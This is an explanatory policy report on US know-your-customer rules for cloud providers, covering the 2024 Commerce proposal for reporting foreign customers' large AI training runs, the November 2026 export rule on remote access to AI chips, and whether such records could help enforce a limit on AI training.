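# Cloud know-your-customer rules: can reports built for export enforcement detect prohibited AI training?

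## What are know-your-customer rules for cloud computing, and what are they for?

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a business to identify its customers and sometimes to report what they do. Banking has the most developed KYC rules. In cloud computing, the rules would apply to infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) companies, which rent out processors, storage and networks.

The United States began moving towards know-your-customer rules for cloud providers in January 2021, to trace foreign hackers who rent American servers. Officials later became concerned that Chinese companies could rent AI chips they were not allowed to buy, and they also wanted to know who was training large AI models. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs. In November 2026 it put export controls on data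 centers abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese and other restricted companies. The department designed neither measure to police an international limit on AI training. Whether the same paperwork could help enforce such a limit depends first on what a cloud provider sells and to whom.

### Who rents what to whom

A large AI model needs thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, judged it impractical for most developers to build and maintain data centers of their own, so developers rent. The chips have an owner, which may be the cloud provider itself or a company that leases its machines to one. The provider sells access over a network. A reseller may take a block of that capacity and rent it on in smaller pieces, and at the end comes the customer whose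 software actually runs. The provider knows the reseller, who pays the bill. It need not know the reseller's customers, and resellers abroad "might not track identity" either, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the January 2024 proposal. (The bureau, BIS for short, is the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls.)

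A service is IaaS if the customer chooses the software. *Executive Order 13984* (2021), which started the American effort, covers any service on which the customer can run software "that is not predefined", including the operating system. The customer may rent part of a machine or a whole one, which is called a bare-metal server. Someone who rents a few thousand such servers can train a model on them, serve a finished model to the public, simulate the weather, or do all of these in turn.

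Using a finished model is different from renting the machines that run it. A person who types a question into a chatbot, or a firm whose program sends text to a model and gets text back, does not control what the chips run and cannot use them to train a new model from scratch. The company that made the chatbot may well be an IaaS customer itself. KYC rules for IaaS therefore apply to the fairly small number of businesses that rent machines, not to the many millions who only use the models.

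### Measuring a training run

The BIS proposal defines a training run very broadly, as any process in which a model uses computing power to learn from data. The model is a huge set of numbers. The chips compare its output with examples, adjust the numbers slightly, and repeat. Every adjustment takes arithmetic, so a run's size is usually measured by its total number of FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on real numbers. This total is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures speed.

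Export controls rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. Nvidia's H100, which AI developers have used very widely, has a TPP of about 15,832. Training commonly uses 16-bit numbers, and with these the H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second (15,832 divided by 16). With 8-bit numbers it performs roughly twice as many, so its TPP is the same whichever format the chip's maker advertises.

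TPP describes a chip and has no time in it. To get from chips to the size of a training run one has to multiply by how long they ran. Take 10,000 H100s for 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds:

10,000 × 7,776,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Chips don't run at full speed all the time. If these averaged 40 percent of their peak, an illustrative assumption, the actual total would be about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. Some of that would go to trial runs and mistakes. Egan and Heim estimate that a project uses perhaps two to four times as much computing in total as its final training run does.

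Cloud providers charge by the chip-hour, so their billing records include the number and type of chips each customer rented and for how long. From these, a provider can calculate the most computation a customer could have done, without looking at the customer's code or data. A customer who rented 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP of capacity from one provider cannot have used more than that to train a model on those machines, but may have used much less or trained nothing at all.

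### The bank model

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules for cloud computing are modeled on those for banks, which identify their customers, verify their identities, monitor their accounts, and report suspicious activity.

Under American rules, a bank must first collect a customer's name, address and identification number, plus a date of birth if the customer is an individual. These rules appear in *Subpart B—Programs* of the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. Because a company can be a front, the bank must also identify its beneficial owners. These are any individual who owns 25 percent or more of the company, plus an individual who controls it, according to *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule* from FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that polices financial crime.

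The bank then verifies the customer's answers. It may examine a passport or articles of incorporation, or compare the answers with a public database, until it can form "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity" of the customer. It needs a procedure for refusing or closing the account when it cannot form that belief. It must also check the customer against government lists of terrorists and keep the identifying details for five years after the account closes.

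A bank first works out what the customer will use the account for and draws up a risk profile, then monitors the account. In a neighbouring part of the code, the eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* requires every bank to report such transactions to the Treasury.

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules appeal to governments because private companies do the checking. Banks already handle payments and keep records for their own reasons, and the law requires them to ask more questions and pass on some of the answers. Cloud providers are in a similar position. Egan and Heim point out that a customer who wants thousands of chips usually has to negotiate with a sales team, and that the provider may already check such a customer to make sure it will be paid. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024), a law firm's note to clients,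 says that export-control and sanctions rules already include KYC duties, though in less detail than the 2024 proposal.

The analogy with banking is weakest at the monitoring stage. A bank sees how much money moves and where it goes, while a cloud provider can see that chips are busy but not necessarily what they are doing. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to look at the customer's data. Egan and Heim did not want to remove that privacy, so they based their scheme on billing records and a statement from the customer about what the computing power was for. They conceded that such a statement is hard to verify.

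Cloud computing rules copied from the bank model would be based on rules that are still being revised. *FinCEN eases beneficial ownership reporting requirements* (ABA Banking Journal, 2026) reported that a Treasury order of February 2026 freed banks from having to identify a company's beneficial owners again each time it opens a new account. On November 17, 2026, the FDIC (2026), a federal bank regulator, welcomed a FinCEN proposal to revise the due diligence rules more generally.

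### Two uses for one customer file

An official who enforces export controls wants to know whether a restricted party is getting computing power. An official who enforces a training cap, an agreed limit in FLOP above which nobody may train a model without permission, wants to know whether anyone is training a model above that limit. These aims are easy to confuse because the same customer can interest both officials.

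The same customer file can serve both the export official and the cap official. Suppose Tanjong Analytics, a company registered in Singapore, rents the 10,000 H100s of the example above for 90 days. The provider collects its ownership papers and finds that its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Shenzhen. The file now records the company's name, its chain of ownership and 21.6 million chip-hours. From the ownership record, the export official learns that a Chinese company has remote access to the chips, meaning that it uses them over a network without ever receiving them. From the chip-hours, the cap official can work out that the customer had up to 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at its disposal. If the cap were 10²⁵ FLOP, the official would have reason to ask what the customer used the chips for.

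Now imagine Red River Models, of Winnipeg, with Canadian owners, Canadian directors and no tie to any restricted country. It rents the same chips for the same 90 days. The export official checks the ownership and closes the file, quite properly. For the cap official nothing has changed, since Red River could have trained exactly what Tanjong could. But if the law requires reports only for the sake of export enforcement, this file may never leave the provider's office, and perhaps nobody there will ever turn the chip-hours into FLOP. (The opposite case exists too. A Chinese military institute that rents 50 chips to simulate airflow is a serious matter for export enforcement and of no interest under a cap.)

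The two officials also worry about different kinds of deception. Export enforcement fails when a restricted company hides behind somebody else's name. A training cap can still work when a customer gives a false name, provided the chip-hours recorded under that name are right, but it fails when one developer splits a large run among many accounts so that none of them looks large. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, and some customers split their cash into smaller sums to avoid the report. Egan and Heim expected AI developers to try the equivalent. Identity is therefore useful to the cap official too, because someone has to notice when six apparently small customers are one large one.

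### Where the idea came from

The American rules began with Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on January 19, 2021. The order does not mention AI. It was aimed at hackers who rent American servers, attack from them, and move to other machines before investigators can get at the evidence. It told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring IaaS providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records of their names, means of payment, contact details and internet addresses.

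Egan, at the Harvard Kennedy School, and Heim, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, published their paper in October 2023. Microsoft and some AI researchers had already suggested KYC for computing power, and the paper developed the suggestion into a scheme for the US government. The paper stated two purposes. The first was to close a gap in export policy. Since October 2022 the United States had restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but nothing stopped a Chinese company from using the same chips through the cloud. The second was public safety. The government had little means of knowing which developers, including American ones, were building the most capable models, and tracking large orders for computing power would be one way to find out.

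They advised against responding to the export problem with a blanket ban on Chinese customers. An exported chip cannot be recalled, and its new owner can pool it with others for any purpose, whereas a provider can switch off a rented chip at any moment and always knows how much the customer is using. They argued that a blanket ban would give up that control, lose American providers business, and encourage China to concentrate on its own capability. They preferred to watch first and to restrict particular customers, starting with companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign parties that need a licence for controlled goods.

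The scheme would require identity checks for customers whose total computing use reaches a threshold, measured in FLOP. Egan and Heim suggested starting at about the amount used to train the leading models of the day, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, whose training cost an estimated $50 million. Only a handful of models would have reached that threshold at the time. Providers would track each customer's chip-hours, send warnings at, say, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and cut off any customer who reached it without passing the checks. They would share information to catch developers who split their purchases among providers, and a new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme. An international body might later set common standards, as the Financial Action Task Force does for banks' customer checks. Egan and Heim left open whether technology companies that train on their own chips should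 keep the same records, which is a large question for any training cap.

Even in this dual-purpose design, most of what reaches the government is about who the customer is. Providers would keep records on everyone above the threshold but report only customers who fit a "high-risk" profile. The suggested warning signs are mostly sanctions listings, directors or owners with ties to a country of concern, and unexplained funding, but one is a request for far more computing power than today's leading models need. Red River Models would probably pass these checks, and its records would stay with the provider. That is reasonable for the oversight Egan and Heim had in mind, since their proposal did not include a ban on training above some size.

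On October 30, 2023, the Biden administration issued *Executive Order 14110*, on AI in general. It told the Commerce Department to propose that IaaS providers report whenever a foreign person uses their machines to train a large AI model that could help in cyberattacks, and that resellers abroad verify their own customers. The legal basis was still the hacking emergency, and in a message to Congress, *House Document 118-75*, the President presented the new reports as a response to "malicious cyber-enabled activities". Yet the duty reached further than export enforcement needs, since a foreign person is anyone who is not American. It would have covered a lab in Winnipeg as well as one in Shenzhen, but not a lab in Ohio. The department combined the two executive orders in a single draft rule, published on January 29, 2024.

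## What did the 2024 Commerce Department proposal require, and what became of it?

The January 2024 draft rule set out definitions, deadlines and penalties in full but did not specify the size above which a provider would have to report a foreign customer's training run. Commerce has not put the rule into force, and President Trump has since revoked the executive order that called for the training reports. The draft is still relevant because those reports would have contained much of the information an official needs to enforce a training cap.

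### A rule against hackers

The draft rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. President Obama declared the emergency in April 2015 over foreign cyber attacks, and President Trump relied on it in Executive Order 13984, as the text in Eastern North Carolina Now's *Executive Order on Taking Additional Steps to Address the National Emergency* shows. The Bureau of Industry and Security also runs export controls, a separate body of rules, but it placed the cloud proposal in a different part of the federal code and kept reports of violations under the two sets of rules separate.

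Given this origin, a large training run matters under the draft only because the resulting model might help someone attack computers. The duties cover both Red River Models and Tanjong Analytics because hackers can come from anywhere. That scope suits a training cap better than a rule limited to Chinese-owned companies would.

The penalties also come from the emergency law. A provider that broke the rule could face a civil penalty of $250,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, Red River's 21.6 million chip-hours would cost about $43 million, so a provider that hid a reportable rental of that size could face a penalty of about $86 million. A court could punish wilful violations with a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

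### Identifying the customer

Each provider would have to write and follow a Customer Identification Program (CIP), its procedure for collecting and verifying customers' identities. Commerce set minimum contents and left the rest to the provider, so a small hosting company could run a different program from one of the four companies that dominate the market. An American reseller would also count as a provider, but it could adopt the program of the company it rents from.

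Under the proposal, a provider would first determine whether the customer and all its beneficial owners, defined much as in the bank rules, are American. Once it had established that they are, the rule would stop applying to the account. Commerce's explanatory text describes a basic set of details that providers would collect from every customer, but the draft rule requires those details only for foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. It lets the provider decide what to ask everyone else, as long as the provider takes reasonable care with anyone who claims to be American.

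A foreign customer would have to give its name, address, email address, telephone number, the places where it will use the service, and its means and source of payment, including the card number or cryptocurrency wallet. A company would also have to name its beneficial owners and the country where it is legally established. The provider would record the IP address, date and time of each login.

Banks also collect an identification number. Commerce decided not to require one because it judged that checking national identity numbers would unduly burden providers and was not necessary to verify someone's identity. It asked for comments on digital forms of identification instead.

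Next the provider checks the answers, using documents, other methods or both, until it reasonably believes it knows who the customer is, the same standard banks use. The check should come before the account opens. If the check fails, the provider follows the steps in its program, which could mean refusing the customer, restricting or monitoring the account while it tries again, or closing the account. Only foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners are checked this way. The provider keeps the records for two years after the account is closed or last used, compared with five years for a bank.

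The provider would normally keep the customer files. Once a year it would send Commerce a certification describing how it verifies identities, how many customers it has, who its foreign resellers are, and how many accounts belong to foreign customers it has failed to verify. The certification would also have to describe the tools the provider uses to detect a large training run. Commerce could require the provider to supply a copy of its written program within ten days, assess whether the provider was complying, and ask for an audit.

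### Resellers and exemptions

Commerce has no direct authority over foreign resellers, so the proposal works through the American providers that supply them. A provider could deal only with foreign resellers whose customer identification programs met the same standard as its own, and it would have to certify those programs every year along with its own. If it received evidence that a reseller had no working program, or was making no good-faith effort to keep hackers out, it would have to take steps to close the account. If it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days. Commerce expected to give providers up to a year to bring their resellers into compliance.

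A provider could be exempted from most of these requirements by showing that it had good defences against abuse. It would need an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program, with a list of warning signs of hacking, ways of detecting them, planned responses, and a senior manager or board committee in charge. Commerce would consult the heads of defence, justice, homeland security and intelligence before granting an exemption. It would favour providers that voluntarily helped the police and joined a consortium that shared threat data.

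The exemption would lift the identification duties but leave the training report in place. An exempt provider might therefore have to name a customer's ultimate owner in a training report even though the rule had never required it to ask who the owner was. A provider can also have security practices that catch hackers without knowing which of its customers are training large models.

### Barring a customer

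The draft would let the Commerce Secretary impose two "special measures". One would prohibit or put conditions on accounts for people in a particular country, if a significant number of people there were using American cloud services for cyber attacks or renting them out to attackers. The other would do the same with accounts for a foreign person with a pattern of such conduct. Before choosing a measure, the Secretary would have to consult other departments and weigh the harm to American providers, legitimate business and foreign policy. A measure would last up to 365 days unless the Secretary extended it.

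Under the draft rule, providers would not have to act on a measure until 180 days after the decision, although the explanatory text gives 30 days. A developer with enough chips can finish a very large training run well within 180 days.

The bigger difficulty for a training cap is that both measures require evidence of cyber attacks. The Secretary would have no grounds for cutting off a foreign developer that trained an enormous model but attacked nobody. The draft does not forbid a foreign customer to train a model of a given size. It comes closest to restricting training in its section on compliance assessments, under which Commerce could recommend that a provider take steps against the risk of a foreign customer training a model useful for cyber attacks. Commerce could also review the transaction under a separate power over technology supply chains.

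### The training report

Section 7.308 of the draft would require American providers to report any covered transaction of which they had "knowledge". A transaction is covered if it is by, for or on behalf of a foreign person and "results or could result" in the training of a large AI model with potential uses in cyber attacks. Foreign resellers would report to their American provider, which would pass the reports on.

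Commerce gave four examples of reportable transactions. In the simplest, a foreign company signs an agreement to train a sufficiently large model on an American provider's machines. In the second, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays part of the investment in cloud credits, with reason to believe that the foreign company will use them to train such a model. Such a deal may involve no ordinary rental contract. In the third, the model is at first too small to report, but the transaction becomes reportable during training because the plans change or the model turns out more capable than expected. In the fourth, an American company trains a model for a foreign client on machines housed in someone else's building, and the company doing the training files the report rather than its landlord.

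The four examples suggest that Commerce had a narrower duty in mind, one that depends heavily on what the provider knows. In each example, the provider is conducting the training itself, has agreed to host it, or has reason to expect it. But the words "could result" leave room for a much wider duty, because any foreign customer who rents enough chips for long enough could train a large model with them, whatever it says it is doing. Under that reading, providers would report capacity, which they can calculate from their bills.

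Commerce took its definition of knowledge from the export regulations. Under that definition, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is happening or will happen, which an official may infer from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or deliberate avoidance of them. A provider could not protect itself by telling its sales staff never to ask what 40,000 chips were for. But if the customer said "weather simulation" and nothing suggested otherwise, the provider would have no knowledge and nothing to report. The draft did not expressly require providers to inspect their customers' work. Commerce had also not settled which warning signs, if any, should create a presumption that a foreign customer was training a large model, and it asked the public for comment.

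The provider would have to report within 15 calendar days of the transaction or of learning about it. It would have another 15 days to answer a follow-up question from Commerce or correct a mistake it discovered in its report. A reseller would have 15 days to report to the provider, which would have to file with Commerce within 30 days of the transaction.

These last two deadlines can conflict. Suppose a reseller signs a contract on March 1 for what it believes is weather simulation, then discovers on April 10 that the customer has been training a reportable model from the start. The reseller has until April 25 to tell the provider, but the provider's own deadline passed on March 31. A final rule would presumably have fixed this.

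Since signing an agreement can be enough to trigger the duty, Commerce could learn of a run before it started. The report would give:

- the customer's name, address, ultimate beneficial owner, payment details, contact details and login records;
- the estimated number of operations in the training run;
- its expected start and completion dates;
- training practices, apparently including the model of the main AI chips (the wording is garbled);
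- how the customer stores and protects the trained model's weights, the numbers that make up the model;
- any security failures in the previous four years that gave outsiders access to model weights or source code.

An official enforcing a training cap would want the second and third items most, because a total in FLOP can be compared directly with the cap and a start date leaves time to ask questions. The report would not include the customer's code or data, or any test of what the model can do. Much of the report's other information could come only from the customer, because a provider ordinarily has no reason to know details such as the customer's past security failures. Commerce nevertheless estimated that a report would take 20 minutes on average.

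The draft defines training broadly enough to include fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model a little further on a narrower set of examples. Developers often do this, and it can take a tiny fraction of the original computation. Commerce suggested that its size test might count the computing power used to "pre-train" a model, which is the long first stage of training. If so, a foreign university that downloaded a very large model and fine-tuned it over a weekend on a few rented machines could be training a reportable model. If the test counted only the operations in the new run, the university would fall far below the threshold. The draft leaves this open, and the answer might determine whether Commerce received a handful of reports a year or thousands.

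### The missing threshold

Commerce defined reportable models partly by whether they could aid or automate cyber operations, such as finding software vulnerabilities, deceiving people into giving up passwords, or spreading disinformation. A model would also have to meet the technical conditions of a "dual-use foundation model" (broadly, a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of adjustable numbers and dangerous abilities) or have other "technical parameters of concern". Because a provider cannot apply such a definition to a model that does not yet exist, the Secretary would publish precise technical conditions in separate interpretive rules and update them as the technology changed.

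Executive Order 14110 set an interim test for which models counted, to apply until the Secretary of Commerce defined the technical conditions. Under section 4.2(c), a model counted if its training required more than 10²⁶ operations and used a cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. The cluster's machines had to be in a single data center and connected by network links of over 100 gigabits per second. A model had to meet all of these conditions, so a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations on a slower cluster did not count.

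That leaves a large gap. Take 50,000 H100s, each performing 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers:

50,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

This is about half the speed in the cluster condition. If the chips average 40 percent of their peak, they reach the total in

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 4.9 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 5.1 million seconds, or about 58 days.

The order did not state which number format to use, but the choice makes no difference here. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, and 50,000 of them peak at 9.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, still just under the threshold. The same cluster, running for a whole year at the 16-bit rate, would perform about 6 × 10²⁶ operations, six times the size condition, without meeting the test. Two such clusters in different cities could also share a single training run, since the threshold applies to each data center separately.

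For American developers, the order applied the same two figures separately. Section 4.2(b), which required companies to tell the government about their own models and machines, made a model reportable at 10²⁶ operations and a cluster reportable at 10²⁰ operations per second. It is hard to see what Commerce would have gained by requiring both for cloud customers, and the Secretary could have separated them in the first interpretive rule. In any case, a drafter of a training cap should not copy the cloud test as it stands. Tanjong and Red River, with 10,000 chips for 90 days, would have fallen below both thresholds, so neither would have appeared in a training report.

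### Objections and replies

Agencies normally answer comments on a proposal when they issue the final rule. Commerce has not issued one, so it has published no reply to the 2024 comments. In the 2024 proposal, it did respond to the 21 comments it received on its September 2021 advance notice about how to carry out Executive Order 13984 (Department of Commerce, 2021). Those comments and responses cover only the identification program and the special measures, because in 2021 the plan did not yet include training reports.

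Most commenters expected the costs to be substantial. Commerce replied by letting providers adapt their programs to their size and risks, and by offering exemptions. Its own estimate ranged from $270,672 to $171.7 million a year. The top figure is more than six hundred times the bottom one, mainly because Commerce did not know how many companies it would be regulating. The low estimate assumes about 25 providers. The high one adds every American telecommunications reseller, 1,812 firms, most of which Commerce did not expect to be selling cloud services at all. It could not estimate the number of foreign resellers, because only the providers know who those are. (Its figure for the government's own reviewing, $409,200, does not follow from the hours and wages it lists, which multiply out to $1.02 million.)

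Some commenters thought the proposal would be futile because competent hackers know how to get past identity checks. Commerce did not rebut this directly. It pointed to risk-based procedures that providers could adjust as threats changed, a reasonable defense against careless attackers that barely addresses the more careful ones.

Many commenters wanted American investigators to regain access to records of who owns internet domain names, which European data-protection law had made harder to get. Others wanted assurance that collecting customer data would not breach that law or California's privacy law. Commerce answered briefly that its proposal was consistent with national and international obligations, either because the law did not protect the information or because an exception applied. The proposal limits who may see the records, inside and outside the provider, and calls for encryption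 or similar protection. But it would still create a dated record of every foreign customer's logins, including those of customers who are not suspected of anything.

Commenters also warned that foreign customers would move to foreign clouds if the U.S. government could bar them from American ones. Commerce said it had tried to limit costs to American business. The draft would also require the Secretary to consider the competitive damage before using a special measure, but that requirement would not stop customers from leaving merely because they dislike the know-your-customer questions.

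This last worry applies more strongly to the training reports, which the draft added in 2024, because a developer planning a very large run has the time and money to compare providers. *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, by Feldgoise and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, supported the customer identification requirement despite its limitations. But it recommended that Commerce hold back the training provisions until it had persuaded allies to adopt complementary rules. Persuading them may be difficult, but the advice is sound if the reports are meant to be complete, since a developer could otherwise avoid them by renting computing power in another country.

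The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, was more critical. In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), it accepted the aim of keeping foreign hackers off American clouds but argued that several deficiencies would make the proposed measures ineffective.

A provider could object to the training report on the more basic ground that it may not be able to see what its customers' chips are doing. The knowledge standard protects such a provider, since it does not have to report training that it has no reason to believe is happening. But this means a provider that sees less has to report less, and an official who received no reports could not tell whether any training had gone unnoticed.

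### After January 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. The revocation is in section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, according to the US Code notes reproduced by CustomsMobile. The law firm Linklaters interpreted the revocation as a signal that the new administration wanted to regulate AI more lightly, in its commentary on a later order, *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*.

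Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed in his first term, appears to remain in force. In June 2025 he amended the 2015 order that declared the cyber emergency, which would have made little sense if the emergency was over. Crowell & Moring's *Trump Administration Cyber Executive Order Revises Prior Administrations’ Requirements* explains that he narrowed the 2015 order's sanctions to foreign persons and left the framework of earlier cyber orders mostly intact. The emergency lapses unless the president renews it each year, so the legal basis needs to be checked regularly.

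The revocation therefore removed the stated basis for only part of the proposal. The identification program for American providers and the special measures come from the 2021 order. Commerce attributed the training report, the interim size test and the specific duties concerning foreign resellers to Executive Order 14110, which Trump revoked. Some of the reseller duties might survive, because the 2021 order also mentions verifying "sub-lessees", people who rent from another renter. A lawyer could argue for the training report too, since the draft rule's list of legal authorities cites the emergency law and the 2021 order but not Executive Order 14110. But Commerce's explanation derives the report from the revoked order alone, and a provider facing an $86 million penalty would certainly point this out in court.

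Commerce has shown little sign of wanting to try. Federal departments publish a Unified Agenda, a periodic list of the rules they are working on. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) lists the bureau's entries at the proposed, final and completed stages in the spring 2025 edition, and the cloud proposal is not among them. One entry concerns cloud computing products and services, but its title places it under the supply-chain power, a different program. A related rule requiring reports from developers of advanced AI models and owners of large clusters was still listed for final action.

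The Department of Commerce announced the latest edition, its *2026 Unified Agenda of Regulations* (2026), on August 14, 2026. It covers the year to the end of October. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket* summarizes the agenda's trade-related entries, including rules due within a year, long-term actions, completed rules and withdrawn ones, but does not list the cloud proposal. The firm selected rules of interest to importers and exporters, so the omission does not prove that Commerce has dropped the proposal, which could still be among the agenda's long-term actions.

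If Commerce took up the draft again, the identification program would be the easiest part to finish, because the executive order behind it is still in effect. American providers would then know more about their foreign customers, but the rule would not require them to report how much computing those customers had used to train a model.

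## What does United States export law now require of those who rent out AI chips?

Since November 19, 2026, a data center outside the United States has generally needed a US license to give Chinese companies, or companies from other countries under a US arms embargo, more computing power than 757 H100s provide. Anyone who sells chips to such a data center must find out whom it serves. These requirements come from BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, so they took effect at once, though BIS is collecting comments until January 19, 2027. With this rule, BIS largely abandons, for AI chips, the view that renting out a computer is not an export.

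### Renting instead of buying

Export controls apply to goods, software and technology that cross a border or change hands. When a Chinese company rents a server in Malaysia, the server stays there, and the company sends in its code and data and gets results back. BIS had advised that selling computing capacity was a service outside the export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, quotes this advice and describes it as widely cited for cloud computing in general.

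The advice became important once the United States restricted the chips themselves. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on November 17 of that year, tightened the first restrictions by basing them on the buyer's ownership as well as its location. A seller now needed a license to send an advanced chip anywhere in the world to a company if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the American list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The purpose, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), was to stop firms in those countries from getting chips through their foreign subsidiaries.

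Tanjong Analytics, the Singapore company with a parent in Shenzhen, could therefore not buy 10,000 H100s without a license, but it could apparently rent them from somebody else's data center across the strait in Johor. The 2023 rule covered chips "for an entity" from a restricted country but did not specify whether this included chips the entity would only rent, according to an article in the National Law Review (2026). The article reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips as operators built data centers there for Chinese customers. It also suggests that some of the chips went on to China illegally.

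### Partial measures in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, the Biden administration published BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, on terms that varied by destination country. It also put export controls on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. Data center operators could apply for a standing authorization, subject to security conditions and, for some, limits on where they placed their computing power.

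Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, but on May 13 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would later rescind it. In February 2026, Morgan Lewis warned clients in *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* that an administration could still enforce the rule. The firm also noted that officials were already imposing many of the same customer checks as conditions in individual deals. The November 2026 rule removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule from the regulations, including the control on model weights.

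When BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it also issued guidance that covered AI training. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, a company that supplied advanced chips or services to a cloud provider should treat it as a warning sign of possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence if the provider would use them to train models for a company from China or another embargoed country. A foreign firm that trained a model for such a customer could be added to the Entity List if the model could support those uses. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) adds that the guidance covered Americans who helped with such training.

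A companion BIS document listed signs that a buyer might be diverting chips, such as having no record of receiving advanced chips before. BIS also told exporters to look harder at data centers above 10 megawatts. None of this set an amount of computing power above which a rental needed a license. A provider had to judge what the customer might do with the finished model, which is much harder than counting chips.

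A different set of customer checks followed in January 2026, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* changed how the bureau reviews license applications for certain chips going to China. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States. The recipient of the chips must also use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using them remotely. The company that screens remote users may therefore be Chinese, and in that case the American government has to rely on its diligence.

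### The license for data centers

The November 2026 rule adds section 744.24 to the export regulations. It attaches the license requirement to the chips rather than to the rental contract. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, needs a license if it knows that they are going to a data center that provides, or will provide, restricted-country companies with access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". Aggregate TPP is simply the sum of the TPP of all the chips in a group. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,832, so the limit works out as

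12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

and the 758th H100 exceeds it. With newer chips the number is smaller. The National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200s or 223 of its B300s would be enough. Tanjong's 10,000 H100s come to about 158 million TPP, thirteen times the limit.

For small orders, the new limit is stricter than the AI Diffusion Rule would have been. That rule would have let a customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license. The two limits are not quite comparable, because the old one counted chips shipped to a customer and the new one counts the access a data center provides. TPP does not account for how long the chips are rented, so renting 800 H100s for a weekend appears to exceed the new limit, while renting 700 for three years does not.

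An operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer over several buildings, because BIS counts access across "linked data centers". These are sites connected, even if only digitally, so that they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. Two sites that share a training run therefore count as one, which was not the case under the interim test in Executive Order 14110. But if Tanjong rents 700 H100s from each of two unconnected companies, each company seems to remain under the limit.

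Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that the rule is also unclear about whether an operator must add up the computing power it rents to unrelated customers. If two unrelated Chinese-owned customers each rent 500 H100s from the same operator, each has access to 7.9 million TPP, which is below the limit, but together they have 15.8 million. A cautious operator will add them up. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the machines that serve restricted-country customers from the rest.

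The license requirement also covers indirect access. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, it applies when a data center's customer has no tie to a restricted country but trains a model for a company from one, takes part in such training, or provides models to such a company. If Red River Models of Winnipeg used its 10,000 H100s to train a model for a client in Shenzhen, the operator could need a license even though Red River is entirely Canadian-owned. It is less clear what counts as "providing" a model, and whether an ordinary chatbot subscription does.

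BIS will decide license applications case by case. The normal license exceptions do not apply, and neither does the usual allowance for foreign-made products with a small share of American parts, so an operator cannot avoid the license requirement by buying a server assembled abroad with Nvidia chips. The rule does not cover computing power rented from a data center inside the United States.

### When the chips stay where they are

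Suppose an operator in Johor lawfully bought 20,000 H100s in 2025 and rented them to European companies. In March 2027 it gives Tanjong the use of half of them. No chip moves and the operator still owns them all, but BIS treats the change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer (in-country)", which requires a license. Whoever has the chips must get the license, even if they had no part in the original export. According to WilmerHale, there is no exception for foreign data centers that American companies run.

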